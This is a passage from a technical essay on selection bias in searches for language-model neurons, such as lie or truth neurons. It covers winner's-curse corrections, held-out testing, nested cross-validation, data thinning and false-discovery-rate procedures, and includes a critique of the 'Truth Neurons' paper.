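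They also explained why the problem had gone unnoticed even though everyone knew about multiple comparisons. Few readers treat a t of 13 for the best voxel as a measure of effect size, but nearly everyone treats a correlation of 0.87 as one. In searches for neurons, nearly everyone reads Cohen's d and AUROC the same way. A scatterplot or histogram of the top-ranked neuron's data doesn't help, because a neuron with no real effect that scored well by chance also produces a clean-looking plot.

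Some replies disputed that the studies' methods were invalid. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argued that testing every voxel in the brain is one valid step for finding regions with a reliable correlation, and that the survey had asked only how researchers plotted their results afterwards. This is a good defence of the claim that a correlation exists, provided the researchers corrected properly for the number of voxels. It doesn't justify using 0.87 as an estimate of the correlation's strength, because that value was still selected for being high.

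Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated, "probably to an even greater extent" than Vul and colleagues had suggested, but attributed most of the inflation to small samples and strict thresholds. Suppose a researcher picks 10 brain regions in advance by anatomy, the true correlation in each is 0.4, and there are 20 subjects. At p < 0.005, only correlations of 0.6 or more are significant, so every significant correlation is too high. In Yarkoni's simulation, they averaged 0.69. With a true correlation of 0.3 and p < 0.001, they averaged 0.73. Yarkoni also cited two studies of the same personality trait. The first, with 14 subjects, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and the second, with 53, found −0.28.

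Yarkoni and Vul disagree less than they seem to, because the overestimate depends on both selection and sample size. In the formula for the overestimate, c comes from the selection and σ comes from the sample size. A small study without selection is imprecise but not biased upwards, and selection inflates the estimate of a real effect only slightly when the sample is large enough.

Vul, Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols and one other participant in the debate later answered the same 14 questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agree that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that slight distortions are common and severe errors less so. They disagree about whether to publish such estimates at all. Nichols would publish them with a clear label if a valid test had already detected the effect, while Vul saw no good reason to. Lindquist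 pointed out that the bias may be small when the true effect is large or the noise is low, and the real neurons with 100 examples per class confirm this. But a reader can't tell that the bias is small without knowing roughly how large the true effect is, which is what the estimate was supposed to measure.

### Adjusting the estimates

The most reliable remedy is to measure the top-ranked neurons again on independent examples. If there are none, a researcher can try to correct the original estimates.

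One approach is shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards zero. Suppose the true effects of all neurons follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The best guess at a neuron's true effect is then

estimate × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If the noise σ is as large as the typical true effect τ, the shrinkage formula halves the estimate. Van Zwet and Cator proved that as the cut-off rises, the bias of the shrunken estimate disappears, whereas the bias of the raw estimate grows. But their proof assumes that the researcher uses the correct distribution of true effects. A single normal distribution fits the running example badly, because 99.9% of the effects are exactly zero. The average squared effect is 0.00064, so with 20 examples per class the formula would shrink an estimate of 1.5 to 0.01, even for a neuron that does discriminate.

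A mixture suits this case better. *Large-scale machine learning-based phenotyping significantly improves genomic discovery for optic nerve head* (2020) assumes that some genetic variants have no effect and that the effects of the others follow a normal distribution. It multiplies each estimate by the probability that the variant has an effect and by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is now the standard deviation of effects among only the variants that have one. The team estimated from their data that 95.8% of variants had no effect.

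In the running example every real neuron has the same effect, so the best guess of a neuron's effect is 0.8 times the probability that the neuron is real. For a neuron with an estimate of 1.5 and 20 examples per class, that probability is about 52%, which gives a corrected effect of 0.42. This result is very sensitive to what the researcher assumes. If the model had 10 real neurons instead of 100, the corrected effect would be 0.08, and nobody searching an unfamiliar model for lying neurons knows how many there are. If the researcher kept the 100 but treated the estimated standard deviation as exact, the corrected effect would be 0.69.

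Tweedie's formula avoids guessing the distribution of true effects. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) revived it for large sets of estimates. If z is a neuron's score in standard errors and p(z) is the density of scores across the whole search, the corrected score is

z + (d/dz) log p(z),

where d/dz means the slope with respect to z. If all the neurons are null, their scores form a standard bell curve, the slope of log p(z) is −z, and the formula corrects every score to zero, as it should. When there are more high scores than the bell curve predicts, the slope is less steep and the formula shrinks them less. Its weakness is that the researcher has to estimate the slope in the far tail, where the top neurons are and where there are few others to estimate it from.

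A different approach corrects each winner separately, using the fact that it passed the threshold. The researcher looks for the true effect μ that makes the observed score most probable among scores that pass. With both measured in standard errors and a threshold of c in either direction, the quantity to maximise is

φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)].

At p < 0.001, the threshold c is 3.29. The correction cuts a score of 3.5 to about 0.6, but lowers a score of 4.4 only to 4.0. It accounts for the threshold but not for the number of neurons tested. The best of 100,000 null neurons typically scores about 4.4, so the true effect behind that score may well be zero.

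Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, describe conditional methods as correcting for the selection bias that comes from passing a threshold, but not for the ranking bias that comes from being near the top of a long list. In their comparison on simulated and real genetic data, these methods tended to perform poorly. Methods that use all the scores together, such as Tweedie's formula, did better, as did a version of the bootstrap.

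*Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes the usual bootstrap correction, which repeats the whole search on random samples drawn with replacement from the original data. Each time, the researcher measures the winners on both the sample and the examples it left out. The average gap between the two measurements is the amount to subtract from the original estimate. This method makes few assumptions, but with 10 examples per class, each sample leaves out only three or four per class. That is too few to measure the winners well, and the same shortage of data caused the inflated estimates.

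### Selecting on one quantity and measuring another

Researchers often select neurons by one quantity and then measure a different one on the same examples. This is valid if the two quantities are statistically independent for neurons that don't discriminate between the behaviours. In simple cases, researchers can check this by asking whether shuffling the labels would change which neurons are selected. Enkhbayar's filter used only average activation, so it passes this check.

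Geneticists use the same kind of filter. The program described in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* discards genes with low average counts before it looks for differences between groups. The paper uses Basu's theorem to argue that, in the simplest version of its model, the average count and the p-value are independent for genes that don't differ between groups. If the two are dependent for genes that do differ, that doesn't create false positives.

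A filter that is related to the test statistic only among real effects need not produce extra false discoveries, so *Moderated estimation* is right to stress the null hypothesis. *Filtering, FDR and power* is too sweeping when it argues that any filter which removes only noise must be related to the test statistic and will therefore produce more false discoveries than the researcher intended. Its main example is still a good warning. A vaccine study had 22 genes at a false discovery rate of 5%, and by first filtering on the size of the difference between groups it extended the list to 65, supposedly at the same rate. When the researchers checked 33 genes with another method, 7 failed. The filter used the group labels, so it had already selected genes whose differences were inflated by chance.

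A filter that seems neutral can still bias the selection when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose there are 10 lies and 90 honest answers, and a researcher wants the most active neurons overall. Averaging over all 100 examples is fine. Taking the midpoint of the lie average and the honest average is not, because it gives the 10 lies as much weight as the 90 honest answers. The average over 10 examples is much noisier, so neurons with a high midpoint tend to be those whose average on the lies is too high by chance. If no neuron truly distinguished lies from honest answers, and all had the same true average and spread, the top 1% by midpoint would appear more active on lies by about 0.7 standard deviations. In a real model the neurons' true averages differ, which would make the bias smaller. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues give the general version of this example and warn that two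 comparisons can look unrelated and still share their errors when the groups are unequal.

Selecting neurons by their baseline activity is even riskier. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that finds no overall change in biological neurons after a manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity beforehand, and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones less. Regression to the mean alone can produce both changes. Someone who picks neurons that are silent on honest answers, then measures how much more active they are on lies, runs the same risk. With 20 examples per class, and again with null neurons that are otherwise identical, the quietest 1% on honest answers would appear to have an effect of about d = 0.6.

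The bias is hardest to spot when two behaviours are compared with the same controls. A researcher might select neurons that are more active on lies than on honest answers, then test whether they are also more active on hallucinations than on the same honest answers. The second comparison is biased even though the hallucinations are new data, because a null neuron may have been selected because its activation on the honest answers happened to be low, and the second comparison reuses that low average. With equal numbers of examples in the three groups, about half of the chance difference carries over, so a null neuron with a spurious d of 1.2 for lying would show about 0.6 for hallucination. The researcher might then conclude that lying and hallucination share a mechanism. Using a separate set of honest answers for the second comparison removes the bias.

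## Testing the chosen neurons on held-out data

A researcher can set aside some labelled examples before the search and use them afterwards to measure the top-ranked neurons again. These held-out data are independent examples that play no part in choosing the neurons or any other setting of the analysis. With 100 lies and 100 honest answers, for instance, the researcher might rank the neurons on 50 of each and hold out the rest.

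### Why a split removes the bias

On the held-out half, the estimate for a selected neuron is again its true effect plus an error, d + e. The error e depends only on the held-out examples, and the selection depended only on the other half. Learning that a neuron won the search therefore gives no information about e, so

E[e | neuron selected] = E[e] = 0,

and the held-out estimate is right on average, apart from the slight upward bias of Cohen's d in small samples.

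In the running example, a search with 50 examples per class selects 173 neurons at p < 0.001, of which 73 are real. On the held-out half, the estimates for the null neurons scatter around 0 and those for the real ones around 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.2.

The split also reduces the multiple comparisons problem, because the researcher tests only 173 neurons on the held-out half. A Bonferroni correction for 173 tests requires p < 0.0003, compared with p < 0.0000005 for 100,000 tests. With 50 examples per class, the smallest d that passes falls from about 1.1 to 0.75. About 43 of the 73 real neurons would pass, and the chance that any null neuron passes would be at most 5%.

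Researchers still need to apply the correction and take some care over which held-out scores they report. If a researcher tests 100 null neurons on 50 new examples per class and reports only the best, that neuron will typically have a held-out d of about 0.5. Reporting the held-out scores of all the selected neurons avoids this bias.

In *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of statistical methods for this problem, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) note that splitting the data lets the researcher use ordinary tests and confidence intervals on the held-out half. The researcher can search the other half as informally as they like, even by looking through neurons by eye, because the tests are valid however the neurons were chosen.

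A 90% interval from held-out data contains the winner's true effect 90% of the time, whichever candidate wins. A correction on the full data doesn't guarantee this. In one of the review's simulations, one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the rest had none. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true effect in 98.3% of all runs, but in only 81.1% of the runs where a candidate with no effect won.

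### Choosing neurons before cross-validating

Many researchers then train a classifier, such as a lie detector, on the neurons they selected. When they have few examples, they usually test it by cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into five parts (folds), train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each fold has been the test set once.

The most common mistake is to choose the neurons using all the examples and then cross-validate only the classifier. This is the same error as in the first brain-imaging demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Suppose all 100,000 neurons are null and there are 20 examples per class. The 50 highest-ranked neurons will have an average absolute d of about 1.3. A classifier that sums their activations, after reversing the sign for neurons that are more active on honest answers, will separate the two classes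 by about √50 × 1.3, or 9 standard deviations. It will score close to 100% in cross-validation but 50% on new examples.

Geneticists made this mistake often enough in the early 2000s that several groups set out to measure it. Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) discussed using gene activity to predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*. Simon (2003) summarises their simulation in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*. The team simulated 20 samples with 6,000 genes each, drew all the values from the same distribution, and arbitrarily called ten samples class 1 and ten class 2. An unbiased error estimate should therefore be around 10 misclassified samples out of 20.

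When the team tested the classifier on the samples it was trained on, it made no errors in 98.2% of the simulated datasets. They then chose the genes using all 20 samples and cross-validated only the classifier, leaving out one sample at a time. This barely helped, as the classifier still made no errors in 90.2% of datasets. When they chose the genes again each time they left out a sample, the median number of errors rose to 11. But the number of errors ranged from 0 to 20, so with ten samples per class, even a correct analysis of pure noise can occasionally give a perfect score.

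Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, studied two real datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. Other researchers had reported that two or three genes could classify such samples with at least 90% accuracy. Ambroise and McLachlan selected genes one at a time. When they used all the samples to select three genes before cross-validation, the error rate was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the error rates were about 15% and 5%. The genes carried information about the disease, but less than the published figures suggested.

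They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could be related to the classes except by chance. The leaky method gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. The correct method gave 40 to 45%. (A classifier that called every sample a tumour would have been wrong 35% of the time, because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours.)

Selecting features on all the data, including the held-out part, inflates results most when the true effect is weak. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, predicted three characteristics of several hundred young people from connections in their brain scans. When they selected the connections using only the training data, the predictions correlated with the true values at 0.80 for age, 0.30 for a reasoning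 test and 0.01 for attention problems. Selecting the connections on all participants added 0.03 for age, 0.17 for reasoning and 0.47 for attention problems. This brought the correlation for attention problems to 0.48, about as strong as many published findings in psychology.

In a much larger survey, *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared correct and leaky analyses on 2,047 datasets. Selecting features on all the data had a negligible effect on most of them, and raised AUROC by only 0.018 on average even in the 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten examples. The gene studies are a much better guide to neuron searches, because Roth's typical dataset had 18 features and about 1,900 examples, while a search of 100,000 neurons with 40 examples has 2,500 features per example. Roth's result on scaling is more reassuring. Standardising each feature on all the data, which doesn't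 use the labels, changed AUROC by at most 0.005.

A milder leak occurs when the researcher chooses neurons on the training examples but uses the test examples to decide how many to keep. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* found both mistakes in published work on genes, and found that a fairly large number of papers still made the more severe one after it had become well known.

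### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation avoids both leaks by putting one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses the settings, and the outer one measures how well the whole procedure works. With 20 lies and 20 honest answers, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the 40 examples into five outer folds, each with four lies and four honest answers. Examples from the same prompt or document go in the same fold.
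2. Put one fold aside. Divide the other 32 examples into four inner folds of eight.
3. For each inner fold, rank all 100,000 neurons on the 24 examples outside it. Train classifiers on the top 10, 50 and 100 neurons, and test them on the eight examples in the inner fold.
4. Keep the number of neurons that did best on average over the four inner folds.
5. Rank all 100,000 neurons again on the full 32 examples, train a classifier with the chosen number of neurons, and test it once on the eight examples from step 2.
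6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, which gives one prediction for each of the 40 examples.
7. To get the final list of neurons, run the inner cross-validation and the ranking on all 40 examples.

A researcher who fixes the number of neurons and all other settings in advance does not need the inner cross-validation, but must still rank the neurons from scratch in every outer fold.

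The accuracy from nested cross-validation describes the procedure, not any particular list of neurons. Simon explains that the final model uses all the data, so no independent examples remain to test it. The five outer folds may also produce quite different lists. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that a repeated selection will generally share at most a few genes with the original. An accuracy of 80% is therefore evidence that some neurons in the model discriminate between lies and honest answers. It is much weaker evidence that neuron 4,146 in layer 16 does, and it gives no unbiased estimate of that neuron's effect.

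The uncertainty is also hard to calculate, because the five accuracies are not independent: any two of the five training sets share most of their examples. Across Roth's datasets, the usual 95% interval, which assumes independence, contained the true value only 55% of the time.

### Truth Neurons

Few searches for neurons describe an explicit guard against double dipping. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Truth Neurons*, a search for neurons that help language models choose true answers over false ones. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Each prompt contained a question with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order.

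The team scored neurons by their contribution to the answer, using a method called integrated gradients. It changes a neuron's activation from a baseline value a₀ to its actual value a in 20 small steps, and measures at each step how sensitive the probability of an answer is to the activation. The neuron's attribution is

(a − a₀) × average sensitivity over the 20 steps.

Li and colleagues calculated this for the true and false answers, then subtracted the false answer's value from the true answer's. A large positive difference means that the neuron favours the true answer.

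They used only questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, they identified the neurons that scored above a set percentage of the highest score, then kept those that met this threshold on at least 40% of questions. To avoid double dipping, they followed Vul and colleagues' recommendation to select neurons on half of the data and test them on the other half, using t-tests with a Bonferroni correction. Going by the models' accuracy, each half would have had roughly 200 to 260 usable questions. This is a sound design for showing that particular neurons favour true answers on questions of this kind.

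The main results come from a different test. The team set the selected neurons' activations to zero and measured the model's accuracy, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50% on TruthfulQA and on this version of TriviaQA, and 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

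| Model | Neurons suppressed | TruthfulQA, none suppressed | TruthfulQA, random neurons | TruthfulQA, truth neurons | TriviaQA, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 63.5, 62.9 | 62.1, 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 58.6, 55.2 | 51.9, 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 60.1, 59.5 | 50.8, 28.1 |
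| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 70.2, 62.4 | 61.3, 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 63.4, 52.1 | 45.2, 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 59.1, 49.9 | 58.7, 55.7 |

Suppressing random neurons changed TruthfulQA accuracy by less than 0.7 points in every model, while suppressing the truth neurons lowered it by 1.4 to 18.8 points. However, the paper describes this test as using "the TruthfulQA dataset" and mentions no held-out half. The questions used to select the neurons were therefore probably among those used to measure the drop.

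A more serious problem is how the team set the percentage threshold in the selection. They started at 20% and adjusted it for each model until suppression produced "a noticeable performance difference" and the model could still follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% to 25%. A drop in accuracy was thus a condition for accepting a list of neurons, so the drop itself is much less informative. If the accuracy used for tuning included the second half of the questions, that half also influenced which neurons reached the t-tests and was no longer fully held out.

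The random neurons had no such tuning, but their effects were so small that trying a few more random sets would be unlikely to produce drops as large as the 12 and 19 points seen in OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B. The selected neurons almost certainly matter for answering these questions. Testing whether they matter for truth in particular would need a tougher comparison, such as with neurons that have equally large attributions but don't favour the true answer over the false one.

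Li and colleagues repeated the suppression test ten times, shuffling the order of the two answers each time, and report that all six drops were significant at p < 0.05. The repetitions can show that a drop doesn't come from the model's preference for answer A or B, but because all ten use the same questions, they can't show that the drop would appear on others. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was already close to guessing before suppression, and the drop of 1.4 points amounts to about 11 questions out of 790. If suppression changed whether the model was right on one question in ten, chance differences between sets of 790 questions would shift the result by about 1.1 points.

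TriviaQA and MMLU provide better protection against selection bias because none of their questions were used to choose the neurons. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 11 points on TriviaQA and 23 on MMLU. But the team reports neither margins of error nor results for random neurons on these two sets. The largest fall was on MMLU in OLMo-2-7B, which scored close to chance after losing 655 neurons, while its TriviaQA score hardly changed. Damage to the model's ability to handle four-option questions would explain this result at least as well as the loss of a general ability to tell true from false.

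### What a split costs

If a researcher has 100 examples per class, uses them all for the search, and applies a Bonferroni correction for 100,000 neurons, they will find about 67 of the 100 real neurons. If they split the examples in half and test the chosen neurons on the held-out half, they will find about 43. The search on half the examples misses 27 of the real neurons, and the held-out test rejects another 30. However, splitting gives the researcher unbiased estimates of the effects and lets them use any method of selection.

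The trade-off is worse with 20 examples per class. A search on half of them, ten per class, at p < 0.001 selects about 100 null neurons and four real ones. With the other ten per class held out for testing, each real neuron has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of passing the corrected test. About nine studies in ten would therefore confirm none of the four, so a failure to confirm any is almost no evidence that the model lacks real ones.

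Small test sets also give very imprecise estimates. If a lie detector classifies 8 of 10 held-out examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%, which includes both guessing and near-perfect detection. With 80 correct out of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. For a single neuron with ten held-out examples per class, the 95% interval for d extends about 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so even a true effect of 0.8 will often be indistinguishable from zero.

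A researcher can use a test set properly only once. Suppose 20 versions of a lie detector all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the researcher tries each on the same 20 held-out examples. If their errors are independent, the best will typically score about 71%. Roth found the same effect on real data. Using the test set to choose between models raised the reported AUROC by 0.04 on average, with increases in 92% of datasets. Redrawing the random split until the results look good also selects on the test data.

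Simon describes an international study of lymphoma that avoided this. The collaborators used two-thirds of their samples to compare several kinds of predictor, agreed on one complete model, and only then looked at the test set. They did not change the model afterwards. A researcher who changes a model after seeing the test results needs new examples for the next test.

### Selective inference and data thinning

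Splitting a small sample leaves few examples for either selecting neurons or testing them, so statisticians have developed methods that use every example for both. These methods rely on stronger assumptions about the data instead of separate examples.

Selective inference uses all the examples to pick a neuron, then asks how its score would be distributed among datasets in which it was picked. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) puts the principle in one sentence: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." Suppose the winning neuron has a score of z standard errors and the runner-up has a score of l. The winner's score must be above l, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below l cut off. If its true effect is μ standard errors, the probability of a score of z or more is

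Φ(μ − z) / Φ(μ − l).

The 95% confidence interval contains every μ for which this probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975.

When the top neuron scores well above the second, the correction barely changes the interval. For z = 7 and l = 4.3, the corrected interval is 4.9 to 9.0, compared with an ordinary interval of 5.0 to 9.0. For z = 4.5 and l = 4.3, the corrected interval runs from −14 to 6. A gap this small, about 0.2, is typical between the top two of 100,000 null neurons. With 20 examples per class, the real neurons' scores centre on 2.5, so the top neuron is unlikely to stand well clear of the second, and the method will usually return an interval too wide to be useful.

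Selective inference also requires the researcher to write down the selection rule exactly, so someone who tried several layers and prompts without keeping a record can't use it. The researcher must also know the distribution of the scores. The calculation above assumes normal scores with known standard errors and independent neurons. Neufeld and colleagues describe two compromises. In data carving, the researcher selects on part of the data but tests on all of it, correcting for the selection. This is more powerful than a plain split, but little ready-made software exists for it. The researcher can instead add a little random noise to the data before selecting, which can make the intervals much shorter.

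Data thinning splits each measurement instead of the examples. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for several common distributions. If a neuron's mean difference x is normal with variance σ², the researcher draws the first part from a normal distribution with mean x/2 and variance σ²/4, then subtracts it from x to get the second. The two parts are independent, and each has half the original mean and variance. The researcher doubles both, selects neurons on the first and tests them on the second.

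For example, with 20 examples per class and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, σ is 0.316. A neuron's difference of 1.2 might split into 0.75 and 0.45, which become 1.5 and 0.9 after doubling. The added noise raises one part by the same amount as it lowers the other, which exactly cancels the tendency of the original error to push both in the same direction.

Thinning in half leaves as much noise in each part as splitting the examples in half would, so it doesn't create information. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and data thinning are special cases of one method. The advantage of thinning is that every example contributes to both parts, so an unusual example can't end up in only one.

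The method depends on knowing σ². If the researcher assumes too small a variance, the two parts are positively correlated and some of the selection bias returns. Assuming half the true variance gives a correlation of 1/3, so a null neuron selected with a spurious difference of 1.2 would still show a difference of about 0.4 in the test. This makes it risky to estimate σ² from the same few examples. With a language model, the researcher can instead estimate it from activations on thousands of unlabelled answers, provided their spread resembles the spread within each class.

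When the researcher keeps the top k neurons, whether a neuron is selected also depends on the other neurons' scores. If neurons are correlated, the added noise then has to match the covariances between them, and 100,000 neurons have about five billion covariances. A fixed cut-off for each neuron avoids this. The normal version of either method is a poor fit for SAE latents because their activations are mostly zero, and averages over ten examples still won't be close enough to normal. With very few examples, collecting more is usually easier than justifying these assumptions.

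### New examples and new datasets

How much a successful held-out test proves depends on how the held-out examples differ from the ones used in the search. At one extreme, they might be the same prompts with different wording. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measured how neurons in a code model respond to elements of Python, such as a "for" loop. It compared results from two sets of prompts that contained the same code fragments but different surrounding code. The paper notes that, because the fragments are the same, agreement between the two sets shows only that the results hold when the surrounding code changes. Similarly, a neuron that reacts to one particular false statement will pass a test on rewordings of it.

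Testing on independent examples from the same source removes selection bias, but it can't reveal a confound that affects the whole source. If the lies in a dataset are longer than the honest answers, a random split will leave them longer in both halves. The held-out half will then give an unbiased estimate of how well a neuron that tracks length separates lies from honest answers, but it won't show that the neuron is tracking length, however large the dataset is.

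A new dataset, with different subjects, wording and ways of eliciting lies, can expose a neuron's dependence on features of the original dataset. It works best alongside a same-source test. Suppose a neuron has d = 1.3 in the search, 0.8 on held-out examples from the same source and 0.3 on a new dataset. Apart from sampling error, the first drop of 0.5 is the winner's curse. The second reflects differences between the datasets. The neuron may partly track length or topic, or it may respond to only one kind of lie. A researcher who skipped the same-source test would see only a fall from 1.3 to 0.3, and couldn't tell how much of it was due to selection.

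Success on a new dataset is convincing only if that dataset doesn't share the confound. Lies written by the same language model, or prompted with the same instruction to be deceptive, may be longer than honest answers in both datasets. Matching the lengths of lies and honest answers in the new dataset would test whether the chosen neurons are responding to length.

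## What statistical corrections guarantee and what they leave untouched

A researcher with too few examples to hold any out can instead use them all and apply a stricter test to each neuron, to account for the number of neurons searched. Several statistical corrections do this. They all limit false positives, but they differ in which measure of false positives they limit and in what they assume about the data.

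### Two error rates

Let R be the number of neurons a researcher reports as discriminating, and V the number of those that do not actually discriminate. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to zero when R is zero. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* because they thought controlling the family-wise rate was often stricter than necessary.

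Controlling the family-wise error rate suits a claim that a single error would overturn, such as "Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 discriminates between lies and honest answers", which is wrong if that neuron is null. Controlling the FDR suits a list of candidates for further work, such as 100 neurons that the researcher plans to ablate one by one. Benjamini and Hochberg compare this to screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads do little harm but too many would burden the second phase of testing.

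If every neuron in the model is null, the FDR and the family-wise rate are equal, because every neuron on a non-empty list is then a false positive. Otherwise the FDR is never higher than the family-wise rate, so a method that limits the family-wise rate also limits the FDR.

### Three procedures

The Bonferroni correction tests each of m neurons at α/m. The probability that at least one null neuron passes is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of passing, which is at most m × α/m = α. This is true no matter how the neurons are correlated.

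Holm's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni under any correlation between the tests and never finds fewer neurons. With 100,000 neurons it rarely finds more, because the threshold rises by less than 0.1% even after 67 discoveries.

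The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate (FDR) to a chosen level q. It ranks the neurons by p-value, smallest first, and finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most i × q/m, where m is the number of tests. It then selects the neurons ranked 1 to i.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate it with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients that included 15 comparisons of outcomes. The table gives the five smallest p-values and the thresholds at α = q = 0.05.

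| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Three results remain significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth is the difference in deaths in hospital, which the trial's investigators had reported as a finding without correction.

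### What the corrections find in the running example

The next table shows the results of applying Bonferroni at 0.05 and Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.1 to the model with 100,000 independent neurons, 100 of which really discriminate between the behaviours. The figures are averages over many searches.

| Examples per class | Real neurons found, Bonferroni | Real neurons found, Benjamini–Hochberg | Null neurons reported, Benjamini–Hochberg |
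|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 | 67 | 95 | 11 |
| 200 | nearly 100 | 100 | 11 |

With Bonferroni correction, about one search in 20 selects at least one null neuron, whatever the sample size. With 100 examples per class, Benjamini–Hochberg selects 28 more real neurons than Bonferroni but also about 11 null ones, which is worthwhile when the goal is a list of candidates.

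However, an FDR of 10% describes the list as a whole, not each neuron on it. With 100 examples per class, the neurons at the top of the list are almost all real. Among neurons that are more active on lies and only just make the list, about two in three are null. A researcher who picks one neuron from a Benjamini–Hochberg list to write about therefore can't claim it has a 90% chance of being real.

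With very few examples, the FDR is even easier to misread, because a search that returns no neurons counts as having a false discovery rate of zero. With 10 examples per class, Benjamini–Hochberg returns nothing in about 88% of searches. For the average over all searches to be 10%, the lists from the other 12% must be about 85% null. With 20 per class, about 37% of searches return something, and on average about 27% of what they return is null. The procedure works as intended in both cases, but someone who reads only the studies that found neurons will see a share of false ones well above 10%.

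### Correlated neurons

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to tests with a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, a higher score on any null neuron never makes high scores on the other neurons less likely. For any other dependence, they proved that dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is enough. For 100,000 neurons this sum is about 12.1, so a researcher who wants an FDR of 10% has to run the procedure at 0.8%. With 100 examples per class, that version would find about 85 of the 100 real neurons in the running example, compared with 67 for Bonferroni.

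Most searches for neurons don't meet the positive dependence condition, because they look for neurons that are either more or less active on lies. For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controlled the false discovery rate (FDR) in such two-sided tests if the scores were normally distributed. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproves this with a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, 96% of the tests are null, and one shared factor pushes the null scores in one direction and the non-null scores in the other. At q = 0.01, the FDR is above 0.0104 when the number of tests is large enough.

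That violation is small. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) also disproves the conjecture, by deriving lower bounds on the worst-case FDR. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) shows that the FDR is at most of order q × log(1/q), so for normally distributed scores a researcher can always lower the FDR by choosing a smaller q.

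A bigger practical problem is that correlation makes the false share of any one list unpredictable, as it does the number of false positives. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests, 10% of them real, at a level of 0.1. The expected false share was 9%. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average false share stayed within 1% of that figure, but its standard deviation across datasets rose from about 1 percentage point to about 5. Sun's theory covers cases where the procedure reports a sizeable share of all the tests. It does not cover a search in which one neuron in 1,000 truly discriminates between behaviours, where the false share is likely to vary even more.

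### The smallest p-value a tiny sample can give

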